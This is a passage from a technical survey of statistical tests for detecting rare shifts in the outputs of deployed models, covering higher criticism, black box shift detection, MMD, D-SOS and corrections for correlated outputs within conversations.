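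The binomial test accounts for uncertainty in the reference counts. With equal samples, a category with one reference output and seven deployed ones has a two-sided p-value of 0.07. A category that never appeared in the reference needs 11 deployed outputs to reach 0.001. If the analyst knew that the category's true rate was close to zero, one or two deployed outputs would be enough.

This difference affects how small a change the method can detect. Donoho and Kipnis use the same kind of model as for rare shifts in scores, except that N^(1−β) categories change instead of n^(1−β) outputs. When every category has a high count, the detection boundary for r is twice the one-sample boundary, so changes must be about 1.4 times as large to be detected. If the reference sample is much larger than the deployment sample, the one-sample boundary applies.

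The penalty is much greater when counts are low. With known reference rates, higher criticism can detect a change with any r above zero in large samples. With two samples of equal size, r must again exceed a boundary. For 100,000 categories, the formula implies that detection would require a gain of about three occurrences in each of 100 changed categories, or about eight in each of 10. These are large-sample limits, so a real monitor would need larger changes. Donoho and Kipnis suspect that a different method might work better when most categories are nearly empty.

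*Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution* (Kipnis, 2020) applied the method to texts of disputed authorship, including the Federalist Papers. The calculation also identifies the words that contributed most to the difference, which are those with p-values at or below the one where the higher criticism score peaks. A monitoring team could use these words to decide which responses to read first.

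Words within a document are not independent, so Kipnis bases the final significance level on ranks instead of the binomial model. He scores each document in an author's collection against the rest of that collection, then ranks the disputed document's score among those scores. A monitor could do the same by dividing the reference sample into batches of the same size as the deployment sample. This requires a large reference sample, because with 19 reference batches the smallest possible p-value is 1/20.

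### How large the evaluation set should be

A reference sample about ten times the size of each deployment sample recovers most of the power lost by not knowing the reference distribution. A monitor that tests 1,000 outputs at a time therefore needs about 10,000 scored evaluation outputs. If scoring is automatic, these outputs need no human labels, and the main work is generating and scoring them. To also estimate how often outputs fall beyond the 1-in-1,000 point to within about 10%, a team needs around 100 reference outputs beyond that point, and therefore about 100,000 in total.

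If the team can collect only 1,000 reference outputs, it should test one cut-off chosen in advance, such as a rating of 10, rather than search the whole tail. In the example, this test has about 57% power, whereas a search with equal local levels would usually miss the shift.

Reusing a small reference sample causes another problem. The permutation test's 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible reference samples, but a team normally draws one and keeps it. Suppose a monitor has 1,000 reference outputs and raises an alarm when at least five of 1,000 deployed outputs exceed their maximum. The average false-alarm rate is about 3%. For the 5% of reference samples with the lowest maximums, it is at least 18% in every period. For about half of all reference samples, it is below 0.1%. The team cannot tell from the reference sample alone which case applies, and a year of weekly tests against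 the same sample would carry the same error into all 52 tests.

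## Two-sample tests on the outputs of deployed models, 2018–2021

Machine learning researchers wanted to use two-sample tests to detect changes in a classifier's inputs when each input was an image with thousands of pixels. Tests that compare such inputs directly lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed comparing the classifier's outputs instead. They called the method black box shift detection because it works with any classifier and needs only its predictions.

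### Black box shift detection

One example is a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the deployed classifier flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. Since the classifier has not changed, the increase must come from a change in the X-rays.

This inference needs no assumptions about the kind of shift, because the distribution of a fixed classifier's outputs can change only if the distribution of its inputs does. A test on the outputs therefore keeps its false-alarm rate as a test for changed inputs. But the reverse can fail, because inputs may change in ways that leave the distribution of outputs as it was. Lipton and colleagues prove that a change in the proportions of the classes always changes the outputs if three conditions hold:

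- The shift is a label shift, so the inputs within each class look the same as before.
- Every class that occurs in deployment also occurs in the training data.
- The classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it predicts each class for each true class, is invertible.

The proof rests on one equation. The share of inputs that the classifier assigns to class i is

q(predicted i) = Σⱼ p(predicted i | true j) × q(true j)

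where p refers to the training period and q to deployment. Under label shift, the conditional probabilities are the same in both periods, so this is a system of linear equations with fixed coefficients. If the matrix of coefficients is invertible, two different sets of class proportions can never produce the same set of prediction proportions.

The equation also gives an estimate of the new class proportions. Suppose the pneumonia classifier flags 90% of patients with the disease and 0.01% of those without it. It then flags 0.1% of patients when the true rate is 0.1%. When it flags 5%, the true rate is (0.05 − 0.0001) / (0.9 − 0.0001), or about 5.5%.

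With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. This condition is easy to meet, but it guarantees detection only with unlimited data. If the classifier flags 60% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, a rise of one percentage point in the disease's prevalence raises the share of flagged patients by only 0.4 points. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues removed part of one class and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's outputs. The test became more powerful as they trained the classifier for longer. With half of the class removed, it was more powerful than a test on the raw images and nearly as powerful as one that used the true labels.

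A classifier may never predict a class that was very rare in training, which leaves the confusion matrix with a row of zeros and no inverse. Testing the classifier's probabilities instead of its final predictions can solve this, because the probability of the rare class may rise even when that class is never the top choice. This is a reason to keep the probabilities from a safety classifier with a rare "severe" category.

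### Maximum mean discrepancy and classifier tests

The main alternatives compare the full lists of numbers that describe each input or output. The best known uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two observations are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical observations and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic combines three averages:

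MMD² = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the deployment sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If nothing has changed, the three averages have the same expected value and the statistic is close to zero. A permutation test supplies the p-value. Because the kernel is computed on all dimensions together, MMD can detect a change in how two variables are related even when neither variable's own distribution has changed. The computing time grows with the square of the sample size. Dolin and colleagues note that the test needs an appropriate kernel. Analysts often set σ to the median distance between observations, which makes the test better at detecting differences in the bulk of the data than in a thin tail.

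A classifier two-sample test trains a new model, often called a domain classifier, to tell reference observations from those collected in deployment. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the samples are the same size and there is no shift, the expected accuracy is 50%, so a binomial test on the accuracy gives a p-value.

### The *Failing Loudly* comparison

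Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these approaches on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They converted each image to one of several representations and then tested for a difference at the 5% level.

| Representation | Numbers per image | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov or MMD |
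| Principal components | 32 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov or MMD |
| Sparse random projection | 32 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov or MMD |
| Autoencoder (a network that compresses images), trained or untrained | 32 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov or MMD |
| Label classifier's class probabilities | 10 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov or MMD |
| Label classifier's predicted class | 1 | Chi-square |
| Domain classifier's prediction | 1 | Binomial |

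The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one dimension at a time, so Rabanser and colleagues ran it separately on every dimension and applied a Bonferroni correction.

They simulated the following shifts, with 10%, 50% or 100% of the data affected:

- Gaussian noise at three intensities
- rotation, translation and zoom at three intensities
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool the classifier
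- knock-out, which removes images of one class
- two combinations of image changes with changed class proportions.

Each test received between 10 and 10,000 shifted images, except that the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because of their computing cost. The results are averages over five random splits of the data. This table shows the share of all simulated shifts that three of the methods detected:

| Images tested | Class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Untrained autoencoder, MMD | Domain classifier |
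|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | – | 67% |

The label classifier's probabilities were the best representation overall, although most of the shifts violated the method's label-shift assumption. Conveniently, a team that deploys a classifier already has these probabilities. The untrained autoencoder gave the best results with MMD.

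Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate one-dimensional tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction. The correction weakens this test only modestly. The critical value for the scaled gap rises from 1.36 for a single test to 1.73 for ten and 2.28 for 784. Detecting a gap of a given size therefore takes about 1.6 times as many images with ten dimensions as with one, and 2.8 times as many with 784.

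Detection depended heavily on the type of shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on class probabilities detected every set of 20 or more images that consisted only of altered zeros. They detected the knock-out shift 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. They missed faint noise 90% of the time even with 10,000 images.

### From 10% affected to 0.1%

The comparison also gives detection rates by the fraction of data affected. The first three columns of results are for Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on class probabilities, and the last is for MMD on the untrained autoencoder:

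| Images tested | 10% affected | 50% affected | 100% affected | 10% affected, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% | 26% |
| 500 | 44% | 68% | 82% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% | – |

These rates are averages over all the types of shift. The tests nearly always detected some shifts and almost never detected others, so 54% is not the chance of detecting a typical shift. Even with 10,000 images, all of them affected, the tests missed 14% of the shifts.

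The smallest setting Rabanser and colleagues tested was 10%, and even for this setting they suggested that outlier detection might be more suitable. For knock-out, the percentage refers to one class out of ten, so the smallest setting removed only about 1% of the images. The results give no direct evidence about a shift that affects 0.1% of outputs, which would change one output in a sample of 1,000 and ten in a sample of 10,000.

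A rough calculation suggests that all three methods would miss a shift that affects only 0.1% of outputs. Suppose the reference and deployment samples each hold 10,000 outputs, and the analyst tests ten class probabilities. An alarm requires a gap of at least 0.024 in one of them. Changing a fraction ε of the outputs can widen a gap by at most ε, so a 10% shift can easily reach the threshold, but a 0.1% shift can add at most 0.001.

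MMD is even less sensitive to rare shifts, because its expected value is proportional to ε². In the running example, seven outputs fall beyond a point where one is expected, so ε is 0.006. If the scores are normally distributed and σ is the median distance, then with 1,000 outputs in each sample the shift adds about 0.00005 to the statistic, which has a standard deviation of about 0.0009 when nothing has changed. Each sample would need roughly 35,000 outputs for the expected value to reach the 5% critical value.

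No domain classifier can have an accuracy of more than 50% + ε/2, which is 50.3% here. Showing with 80% power that the accuracy is above 50% would take about 170,000 outputs in each sample, half of them for training. The test needs this many because it measures accuracy over all outputs, and the classifier can do no better than chance on 99.4% of them.

### Alarms about harmless differences

The tests also detected a shift between the training and test images supplied with MNIST, which researchers usually treat as random samples from one distribution. When Rabanser and colleagues examined the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set, they found many sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A direct comparison of the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the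 Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The tests correctly detected a difference between the two sets, but that difference hardly affects a digit classifier. The same happened with COIL-100, a collection of objects photographed from all angles. The tests distinguished photographs taken from one half of the circle from those taken from the other half, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

To separate harmful from harmless shifts, Rabanser and colleagues suggest ranking the deployed images by how confidently the domain classifier assigns them to deployment, obtaining true labels for the top-ranked images, and checking the original model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images. The method requires a person or system that can supply correct labels.

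Two-sample tests raise more harmless alarms as samples grow. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored sales forecasts at IBM on three real datasets. They found statistically significant drift in both the inputs and the predictions, while forecast accuracy remained stable. Their largest dataset has about 13 million product and location combinations. With two samples of that size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is about 0.0005, a difference few businesses would care about.

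A larger reference sample is worth having because it increases power in the tail. But the analyst then also needs to report the size of any difference and check that the evaluation and deployed outputs came from the same kind of traffic. If they did not, as with MNIST, an alarm may reflect how the evaluation set was assembled.

### D-SOS, a test for worse outputs

Another response is to change the null hypothesis. Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, proposed D-SOS, short for "dataset shift with outlier scores", which first appeared as a preprint in 2021. Instead of equal distributions, its null hypothesis is that the deployment sample is not substantively worse than the reference. The procedure is as follows:

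1. Give each observation an outlier score, where higher means worse. The score could be a measure of how isolated the observation is, the size of the model's error, the model's uncertainty or a domain classifier's output. A toxicity rating would also work.
2. At each threshold, calculate the share of each sample that scores above it, called the contamination rate.
3. Average the deployment sample's contamination rate over the reference distribution, giving each threshold the weight (1 − t)², where t is the reference sample's contamination rate.
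4. Obtain a p-value from a permutation test with up to 1,000 shuffles.

If the analyst fitted the scoring function to the pooled data, she has to refit it after every shuffle. A rating from a fixed judge does not need this step. The reference scores must also come from data the model did not train on. *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, the R-universe documentation for Kamulete's software, warns that comparing scores on training data with scores on new data invalidates the test, because the training scores are too favourable.

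D-SOS is one-sided, so an improvement does not trigger an alarm. Its weights also make it less sensitive to changes among low scores. The weight is close to 1 at the top of the reference distribution, 0.25 at the median and 0.01 at the 10th percentile.

In terms of the tail probability u, the statistic simplifies to

T = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ)³ / 3

When nothing has changed, the expected value of D-SOS is 1/12. D-SOS is a mildly weighted average. The most extreme output possible contributes 0.333, and an output at the edge of the top tenth contributes 0.243. In effect, the "bad tail" covers most of the upper half of the distribution.

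The seven outputs therefore have little effect on T. Six extra extreme outputs in 1,000 raise T by 0.0015, but its standard deviation is 0.0042 with 1,000 outputs in each sample. A test at the 5% level has about 10% power and would need about 49,000 outputs in each sample to reach 80%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need 72,000, but even 49,000 is far too many for most monitors. D-SOS does much better when all outputs become slightly worse. If normally distributed scores rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, D-SOS raises an alarm about 65% of the time with 1,000 outputs in each sample.

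Simulations by Kamulete, covering 144 combinations of sample size (400 to 1,600), dimension and type of shift, support the same conclusion. With a domain classifier's output as its score, D-SOS was clearly better than an ordinary classifier test in 60 combinations and practically equal in the other 84. Part of this advantage came from D-SOS not having to hold back half the data for training. When it used the same split as the classifier test, it was better in 34 combinations and never worse.

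D-SOS had more mixed results against the energy test, a relative of MMD, with 37 wins, 26 losses and 81 ties. It did worse on two types of shift, including contamination, in which 1%, 2% or 4% of the new observations came from a group absent from the reference. This is the closest of the simulated cases to a rare shift. Kamulete explains that the statistic is deliberately resistant to outliers, which prevents false alarms. That resistance is a disadvantage for a team looking for a few dangerous outputs.

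The claim that D-SOS ignores negligible changes is also only partly true. Compared with a test of equality, D-SOS ignores improvements and gives less weight to changes among low scores, but it has no margin for acceptable deterioration. It calculates its critical value by shuffling, which assumes that the two samples are exchangeable, so with enough data even a trivial rise in the scores will trigger it.

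*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) raises two further objections to D-SOS. The first is that D-SOS measures harm by outlier scores. The paper recommends measuring the rise in the model's actual errors, or in another loss chosen in advance, which is a better definition of harm but needs labels. The second is that D-SOS runs once on a completed sample, so it does not control false alarms in continuous monitoring.

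### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Most recent comparisons still use large shifts. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested the detectors in two widely available monitoring libraries on aerial photographs. They used windows of 16, 32 or 64 images, all from a different dataset than the reference. The Cramér–von Mises test, which averages the squared gaps between the two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares a classifier test with Kolmogorov–Smirnov, MMD and the Wasserstein distance on simulated one-dimensional data, using 20,000 points per case.

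*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tested shifts in smaller fractions of the images. It first repeated part of *Failing Loudly*, using raw pixels and random projections but not classifier outputs, and obtained similar detection rates. With noise in 10% of the images, the median p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels fell below 0.05 only at a sample size of 10,000. With rotations, translations and zooms in 10% of the images, no method's median p-value fell below 0.05 at any sample size.

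They then changed labels in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. When 5% to 10% of the labels changed over the whole stream, a fast approximation to MMD detected 80% of the affected windows, with false alarms in 3% of the others. When 0.29% to 0.57% changed, neither of the two best methods could reliably distinguish affected windows from unaffected ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised an alarm in every window at every setting, because the table included columns similar to identification numbers, which differed between the reference rows and every window.

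The choice of tests probably contributed as much to the failure at small fractions as the size of the change did. In the affected windows, up to 1.4% of labels changed, which raised the share of positive labels from 22% to about 22.6%. With 100,000 randomly drawn reference rows and millions of rows in each window, comparing the two shares would show a difference of more than four standard errors. Pullu and colleagues instead combined the label with the other columns and took their reference from the first rows of a table rather than at random. They caution that a different alarm threshold might change the result.

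No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to include a tail-weighted statistic such as higher criticism or the equal-levels test, so the case for using those tests on model outputs rests on theory, calculation and simulated data. An earlier paper, *Detecting Weak Distribution Shifts via Displacement Interpolation* (2023), compares a new procedure with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on shifts that lie mainly in the tails. Giving the tails more weight increased the new procedure's power, but it still had too little power to detect the shift in the hardest setting.

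## Correlated outputs, from 2008

Deployed outputs are rarely independent. The answers in one conversation share a user and a topic, a company's template produces almost the same prompt thousands of times a day, and each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. Rabanser and colleagues tested images drawn at random from fixed collections, so one image gave no information about the next. The 2019 version of their paper, *Failing Loudly*, named correlation between adjacent time steps as an open question for monitoring live data.

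Statisticians had encountered the problem of correlation earlier, in work on higher criticism from 2008 onwards. Positive correlation makes the number of outputs beyond a cut-off vary more from sample to sample, without changing the expected number. A critical value calculated for independent outputs therefore gives too many false alarms.

### What a group of outputs is worth

Suppose the n deployed outputs come in independent groups of m, such as conversations with m answers each. (In this section m is the size of a group, not of the reference sample.) Mark each output 1 if its tail probability u is at or below a cut-off t, and 0 otherwise. Each mark has variance t(1 − t). If two marks from the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of the group's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

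m t(1 − t) + m(m − 1) ρ t(1 − t) = m t(1 − t) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding the variances of the n/m groups gives n t(1 − t) [1 + (m − 1)ρ], whereas independent outputs would give n t(1 − t). The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the variance inflation, and n divided by it is the effective sample size.

For 1,000 outputs from 100 conversations of 10 outputs each, with ρ = 0.3, the variance inflation is 3.7, so the sample is equivalent to about 270 independent outputs. Longer conversations would add little, because 100 conversations can never be equivalent to more than 100/0.3, or about 333, independent outputs.

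When groups differ in size, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, which gives large groups a lot of influence. For example, one conversation of 100 answers plus 900 unrelated outputs gives m = 10.9. At ρ = 0.3, this sample is equivalent to about 250 independent outputs, slightly fewer than for the 100 conversations of 10.

If ρ is the same at every cut-off, correlation multiplies the standard deviation of every gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by √3.7, or 1.92. The two-sided 5% critical value of 1.36 is then equivalent to 0.71 for independent outputs, so the test flags about 70% of unchanged samples instead of 5%.

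The condition on ρ holds when the correlation comes from exact repeats, so that two outputs in a group are either identical or unrelated. If the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, the correlation between the marks is 0.19 at the median and only 0.014 at t = 0.001. The variance inflation is then 2.7 at the median and 1.13 at t = 0.001. False alarms occur less than 70% of the time, but the gap at the median alone exceeds the critical value about 10% of the time. An analyst should therefore estimate ρ from the marks at the cut-off she cares about, not from the raw scores.

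### Seven outputs from one prompt

A single group has much more influence in the tail than in the middle. Seven outputs from one prompt can add at most seven to the count in the upper half of the distribution, where 500 are expected and the count varies by about 16 anyway. In the top 0.1%, where one is expected, the same seven outputs are all the evidence in the running example.

Suppose an application sent one prompt seven times and received the same response each time. The seven extreme outputs are then one event, and its probability depends on how repetitive ordinary traffic is. If all the traffic came in sets of seven identical outputs, there would be about 143 sets, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top 0.1%. Seven or more extreme outputs would then appear in 13% of unchanged samples, compared with 0.008% if outputs were independent. If this prompt was the only repeated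 one, the probability would be about 0.1%.

Correcting for the effective sample size is not enough here. With sets of seven, the variance inflation is 7 and the standard deviation of the count is 2.6, so an excess of six is 2.3 standard deviations. A normal approximation then gives a p-value of about 0.01, a tenth of the true value. The approximation fails because the count can only be 0, 7, 14 and so on.

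### Higher criticism under strong dependence

*Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) studies a long series of n normally distributed values in which nearby values are almost equal. The correlation between two values falls steadily with distance and reaches zero once they are ℓ places apart. ℓ grows as a power of n, so in longer series, values further apart are correlated.

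To a first approximation, higher criticism then behaves as if the series consisted of n/ℓ blocks of identical values. Its effective sample size is n/ℓ, and its critical value must be about √ℓ times as large. With 1,000 outputs and a range of ℓ = 10, the effective sample size is 100 and the critical value must be roughly three times as large. About ℓ times as many values must change for the test to perform as well as it does on independent data.

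Hall and Jin also report that short-range dependence leaves the main features of higher criticism unaltered. But this result concerns large samples, where a fixed factor such as the variance inflation of 3.7 eventually becomes negligible next to a power of n. With 1,000 outputs, that inflation still raises the false-alarm rate far above its intended level.

In their simulations, a longer range makes shifts harder to detect. Each row below comes from 100 simulated series of 65,536 values, with a critical value of 1.7 × √ℓ. The second column gives the number of changed values and their shift in standard deviations, both calculated from the settings.

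| Range ℓ | Changed values | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37, shifted by 3.2 | 25% | 4% |
| 9 | 84, shifted by 3.0 | 2% | 10% |
| 28 | 194, shifted by 2.8 | 2% | 21% |
| 84 | 446, shifted by 2.6 | 3% | 41% |

The test missed ten times as many changes at the longest range as at the shortest, although 12 times as many values had changed. With about a million values, it missed at most 2% at any range. The 25% in the first row also shows that multiplying a critical value by √ℓ does not guarantee the intended level. Hall and Jin expect users to find the critical value from experience with the series or by simulating a model of it.

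The large-sample threshold for the test based on the single most extreme output stays valid under much stronger dependence than the unadjusted critical value for higher criticism does. In a finite sample, the test's Bonferroni threshold is valid under any dependence, but the test still usually misses the seven outputs.

### Innovated higher criticism

Correlation can also help. If an output's neighbours largely predict its score, an unexpected jump stands out against the prediction more than against the full spread of scores. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, built a test on this idea. It requires the correlation between every pair of values, and it works as follows:

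1. Replace each value by the difference between it and its best prediction from earlier values, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If nothing has changed, the results are independent and standard normal.
2. A changed value now stands out more, but it also leaves traces in the next few positions. Combine each value with these traces into a single, stronger one.
3. Apply higher criticism to the results, with a critical value that allows for the correlation that step 2 brings back.

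Hall and Jin proved that independence is the hardest case for detecting scattered changes. When neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.4 and all other pairs are uncorrelated, the smallest detectable shift is 23% smaller than for independent values. In a simulation with this correlation, where 32 of 1,000 values changed, the lowest achievable sum of the false-alarm and miss rates was 14% for standard higher criticism, 3.5% after step 1 alone, and 0.5% for the full method.

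For 100 conversations of 10 normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.3, their formula implies a gain of about 13%. But the formula assumes that the changed outputs are scattered at random, so that a conversation rarely contains more than one. If a fault raises all ten scores in a conversation by the same amount, they provide only as much evidence as 2.7 independent scores, because the shift looks like ordinary variation between conversations. Faults of this kind, such as Anthropic's sticky routing, seem at least as likely as scattered ones.

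The correlation matrix is hard to obtain. Hall and Jin suggest estimating it from a longer record of the same process. For 1,000 outputs, about six of them changed, their condition points to a record well above 6,000 outputs, but this is only an order of magnitude because the condition is for large samples. Exact repeats are also a problem because two identical outputs have a correlation of 1, so the matrix has no inverse, and step 1 needs one.

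### Generalized tests from genetics

Geneticists often test neighbouring single-letter DNA variants as a group, and these tests are correlated because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. To account for the correlation, generalized higher criticism divides the excess count at each cut-off by a standard deviation calculated from the correlation matrix, instead of the one for independent tests. In the running example, with conversations of 10 and ρ = 0.3 at the cut-off, the standardised excess would fall from 6.0 to 3.1.

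Sun and Lin (2017), in *Set-Based Tests for Genetic Association Using the Generalized Berk-Jones Statistic*, replaced the whole distribution of the count. In place of the binomial distribution, their version of the Berk–Jones statistic uses an extended beta-binomial distribution, with a mean of dλ for d tests and a variance of

dλ(1 − λ) [1 + (d − 1) γ/(1 + γ)]

This is the variance inflation formula again, with γ/(1 + γ) as the average correlation over all pairs of marks. When γ is zero, the test becomes the ordinary Berk–Jones test.

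The beta-binomial model can quantify the effect of partial dependence. With 1,000 outputs in conversations of 10 and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 at the cut-off, seven or more outputs land in the top 0.1% about 2.6% of the time. If the scores are instead normal with a correlation of 0.3, the correlation at the cut-off is only 0.014, and the same result occurs about 0.035% of the time. The equal-levels test requires a local p-value of 0.12% or less at 1,000 outputs, so the alarm remains significant in the second case but not the first. Telling the two cases apart takes data from the extreme tail, where a reference sample has the least.

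Sun and Lin checked the false-alarm rate with 20 million simulations. At a nominal 1%, it was between 0.85% and 0.97% in three genetic settings. At a nominal 1 in 100,000, it was 1.5 in 100,000 for sets modelled on real genes. They also compared power for sets of 100 variants. Generalized higher criticism did best when one to three variants had an effect, and generalized Berk–Jones did better when somewhat more variants did. Strong correlation among the variants with no effect reduced that advantage.

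Little has been established about equal local levels for correlated data except by simulation. *ADELLE* (Akinbiyi, McPeek and Abney, 2025) extended the test to such data. When the p-values are dependent, the i-th smallest no longer follows a beta distribution, so ADELLE approximates its distribution with a beta-binomial count. It then finds the overall p-value by simulating up to 20 million draws of normal data with the estimated correlation matrix. In the paper's simulations, variants affected between 0.1% and 2% of 10,000 traits, and ADELLE's power was either the highest of eight methods or not significantly below the highest.

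Akinbiyi and colleagues cite an optimality result for equal local levels, but it covers independent values, and there seems to be no proof that such a test reaches a detection boundary under dependence. ADELLE's false-alarm rate is accurate to the extent that the normal model and the estimated matrix are.

All these methods need a correlation matrix, which is easier to estimate in genetics than in monitoring. The same DNA positions occur in every person, so researchers can estimate the correlation between any two of them from many people. Sun and Lin use a public reference panel when they have only summary results. A particular pair of deployed outputs occurs once, so a monitoring team can estimate their correlation only by assuming a structure, for instance that all pairs of answers within a conversation have the same ρ.

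| Method | What it needs to know | Could a monitoring team know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher criticism with a larger critical value | The range of dependence, or a model to simulate | Roughly, from a long record of unchanged outputs |
| Innovated higher criticism | The correlation of every pair of outputs | Only under an assumed structure, and not with exact repeats |
| Generalized higher criticism, generalized Berk–Jones, ADELLE | The same matrix, with approximately normal scores | Only under an assumed structure |
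| Most extreme output alone | Nothing | Yes |

The generalized tests are better suited to monitoring several scores for each output. A team that computes thirty scores for every output can estimate the correlations between the scores from thousands of outputs, then test all thirty together. *An Omnibus Test for Detecting Multiple Phenotype Associations* applies generalized higher criticism in this way to several traits measured in the same people.

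### Shuffling whole groups

A permutation test doesn't solve the problem if it shuffles single outputs, because this breaks up the groups. In the real data, all ten answers from a conversation are on the same side of the comparison. After a shuffle, about five are labelled "reference" and five "deployment", so an unusual conversation affects both sides and its effect largely cancels out. The shuffled statistics therefore vary too little, which makes the real one look more extreme than it is.

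When each side has 1,000 outputs in conversations of 10, with the same ρ = 0.3 at every cut-off, a nominal 5% Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calibrated this way raises false alarms about 70% of the time. The rate is about 41% if only the deployed outputs come in conversations and the reference outputs are independent. More shuffles do not fix this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

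The remedy is to shuffle labels by conversation, so that all outputs from one conversation stay on the same side. Suppose each side has 100 conversations, with seven extreme outputs on the deployment side and one on the reference side. If the seven come from different conversations, at least seven of the eight extreme outputs land on the deployment side in about 3% of shuffles, much as before. If all seven come from one conversation, that conversation lands on the deployment side in half of the shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.5.

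Group permutation needs no estimate of ρ and works with any statistic, including higher criticism and the equal-levels test. (The local levels are then no longer equal, but the overall level is correct.) Whole groups must be exchangeable when nothing has changed, so the reference must contain conversations of the same kind and length as those in deployment. If a team's evaluation set contains only unrelated single prompts, it is not a suitable reference, but the team could instead run whole conversations through the model before release or use an early period of deployment that it has checked by other means.

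### One score per group

A simpler approach is to reduce each group to one number and apply the ordinary tests to those numbers. Picking one answer at random from each conversation makes the outputs independent, but it discards most of the evidence about a shift in a rare output. With 100 conversations, a known reference rate of 1 in 1,000 and a true rate of 7 in 1,000, a test at the 5% level detects the shift only about 16% of the time.

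Keeping the most worrying score from each conversation is much better. When nothing has changed and answers are otherwise independent, about one conversation in 100 has a maximum score beyond the cut-off. An alarm at four or more such conversations has a level of about 2% and, if the changed outputs are scattered across conversations, a power of about 91%, compared with 92% for the test of all 1,000 independent outputs. If the changed outputs are all in one conversation, they count only once, which is correct for a repeated prompt.

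The analyst must compare these maxima with those of reference conversations of matching length. A conversation of 20 answers is about twice as likely to contain an extreme score as one of 10, so longer conversations alone would otherwise trigger an alarm. The same reasoning supports scoring a whole response as one observation rather than treating each token as one.

For repeated prompts, the equivalent step is to keep one response, or the highest score, for each distinct prompt. A fault confined to the most popular prompt then counts only once, even though it may affect thousands of users. The most frequent prompts are therefore worth checking separately, by sending each one many times to both the evaluated model and the deployed one. Repeated responses to a fixed prompt are independent if the model generates each one afresh, so the ordinary two-sample tests apply.

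### Time series without clear groups

Sometimes the dependence has no natural boundaries, as when scores drift over the day with the mix of users. One option is then thinning, which keeps every k-th output, with k large enough for the correlation to have faded. Thinning loses little information when dependence is very strong, since by Hall and Jin's result higher criticism gains almost nothing from the other outputs in a block. It wastes more when dependence is weaker. In the earlier example, keeping one output in ten leaves 100, whereas the full sample was equivalent to 270 independent outputs. Thinning also fails if the dependence returns at longer gaps, as it does when a template runs at the same time every morning.

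A block bootstrap keeps all the outputs. The analyst divides a long reference record into blocks of consecutive outputs, draws blocks at random with replacement until she has a series as long as the deployment sample, and computes the test statistic between that series and the full record. She repeats this a thousand times to see how large the statistic gets by chance when neighbouring outputs stay together, and uses the 95th percentile of the results as the critical value. If the record is not much longer than the deployment sample, she should resample the reference side of the comparison too.

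The method assumes that the process was stable throughout the record, and it needs many blocks, each much longer than the range of dependence. Unlike group permutation, it is only approximately valid, and the approximation is weakest in the tail. For example, a record of 10,000 outputs has about ten in the top 0.1%. If those ten came from two conversations, the bootstrap can reproduce only the clustering of extreme outputs seen in those two conversations.

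All these remedies depend on choosing groups that are independent. If one user holds twenty conversations, shuffling conversations still treats correlated outputs as independent. A fault like Anthropic's sticky routing requires grouping by user, while a shared template may require grouping by the customer whose application sends the prompts. Larger groups are more likely to be independent, but there are fewer of them. A sample with only five customers contains very little independent evidence, even if they generate thousands of outputs.

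## Changing inputs, 2021–2026

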